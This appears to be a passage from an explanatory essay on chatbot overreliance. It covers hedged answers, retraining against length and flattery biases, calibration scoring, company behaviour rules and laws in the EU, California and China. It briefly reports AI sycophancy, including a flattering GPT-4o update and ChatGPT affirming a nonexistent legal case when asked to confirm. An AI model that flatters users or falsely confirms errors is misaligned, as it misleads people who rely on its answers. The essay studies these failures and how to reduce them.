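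Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems more useful than a general warning. In the first-person group of the 2024 experiment, 34% said they had used their own web search when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a system should also tell users what to do about its limits. Advice such as "Ask your pharmacist before you drink any" gives a patient someone to check with, unlike "AI can make mistakes".

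Financial stakes alone may not make people more cautious. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who stood to lose money for a wrong answer were not significantly more likely to decline to answer, with or without AI. A general reminder to be careful seems unlikely to do more.

In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends first-person expressions of uncertainty but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. It advises developers to test such attempts with their own users. The results on highlighting support that advice.

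### Changes to training

Developers can also correct the preferences that shape a model's manner. Suppose that specialists select pairs of equally accurate and complete answers, and that raters prefer the longer one 60% of the time. The usual formula for learning from such choices is:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 60% preference for the longer answer corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers could subtract this amount from the longer answer's score, and make similar corrections for praise or formatting. If they corrected too much, the model might leave out an exception that a patient needs to know. They could reduce this risk by adding pairs in which specialists prefer a plain, correct answer to a polished, wrong one, and pairs in which the longer answer is better.

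Developers can reward calibration with the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *c*, its expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term by changing what it says, so it does best when *c* equals *p*. It then loses points for claiming more confidence than the evidence supports, whereas raters might have rewarded it for doing so.

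A similar rule can teach a model when to decline. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. A right answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average. At 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and an answer with the same 80% chance loses one point on average. By setting a higher threshold for drug doses than for films, developers could train a model to answer a film question but decline a dose question when it is equally sure of both.

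These methods need reliable marking, which is hard to get for open-ended advice.

Developers should also test models on the way people write when they are upset, because the warm models in Ibrahim's experiment lost more accuracy when users were sad. A company could put each test question to its model in a neutral form, with a sentence expressing sadness, with a false belief, and with both. It would then hold back any version whose accuracy fell by more than a set amount in any of these forms. Karnatak and colleagues say a model should also keep signaling its limits when a user questions an answer or asks for confirmation. Testers should therefore follow each wrong answer with "Are you sure?", because when Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar question, it replied that a nonexistent case was real.

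### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for their models' behavior. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not flatter users. It rules out even white lies, and false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also says Claude should not encourage kinds of reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

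OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models to express uncertainty, avoid sycophancy, and keep the facts in an answer the same however the user phrases the question. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking puts a confident error below admitting ignorance, but doesn't specify how much worse it is. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 8 points, no answer scores 0, and the model has a 30% chance of being right. If a hedged wrong answer loses 2 points, the model should answer, because it gains 1 point on average. If a hedged wrong answer loses 10 points, the model should decline. Both choices of points fit the ranking, so a company still has to decide how serious an error is in each subject.

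Anthropic's rule against misleading emphasis comes closer to addressing surface cues. But a model could follow both companies' rules, giving honest praise and a sincere but mistaken answer, and still make people more likely to believe the mistake. Developers also need to test whether their models follow the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

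### What the law covers

The laws that come closest to this problem mostly deal with mistaken identity, manipulation and emotional harm. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That corrects the false belief that concerned Marchegiani in her essay, but it does little for someone who knows ChatGPT is a machine and trusts its tone anyway. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know the chatbots aren't human.

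Article 5 of the same act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that told its chatbot to invent medical checks in order to sell a product could well fall under the ban. An ordinary friendly tone that makes people slightly more likely to believe errors probably wouldn't, even if the errors added up across millions of users.

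California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet users' social needs and sustain a relationship with them. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they aren't talking to a person. People harmed by violations can sue. The law doesn't set standards for the accuracy of factual answers, and it excludes bots that only provide customer service.

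China has rules specifically for human-like AI services. According to AI Laws' *The Illusion of Sentience*, the country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the rules have since taken effect. They prohibit fostering emotional dependency, damaging people's relationships, facilitating self-harm and making false promises that impair users' behavior. They address a chatbot's manner more directly than a simple disclosure requirement does. A brief, polite and wrong answer about grapefruit juice still seems to fall outside them, because it makes no emotional appeal and creates no dependency.

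AI Laws also reports that the EU has extended product liability to AI and to psychological harm. Liability could give companies a reason to prevent errors, but a patient with muscle damage would have to suspect that a chatbot's advice caused it and then prove it. Regulators could instead require companies to publish audits of how a chatbot's manner affects trust in right and wrong answers. They could then act on the measured effects without proving what a company intended or waiting for someone to be harmed.
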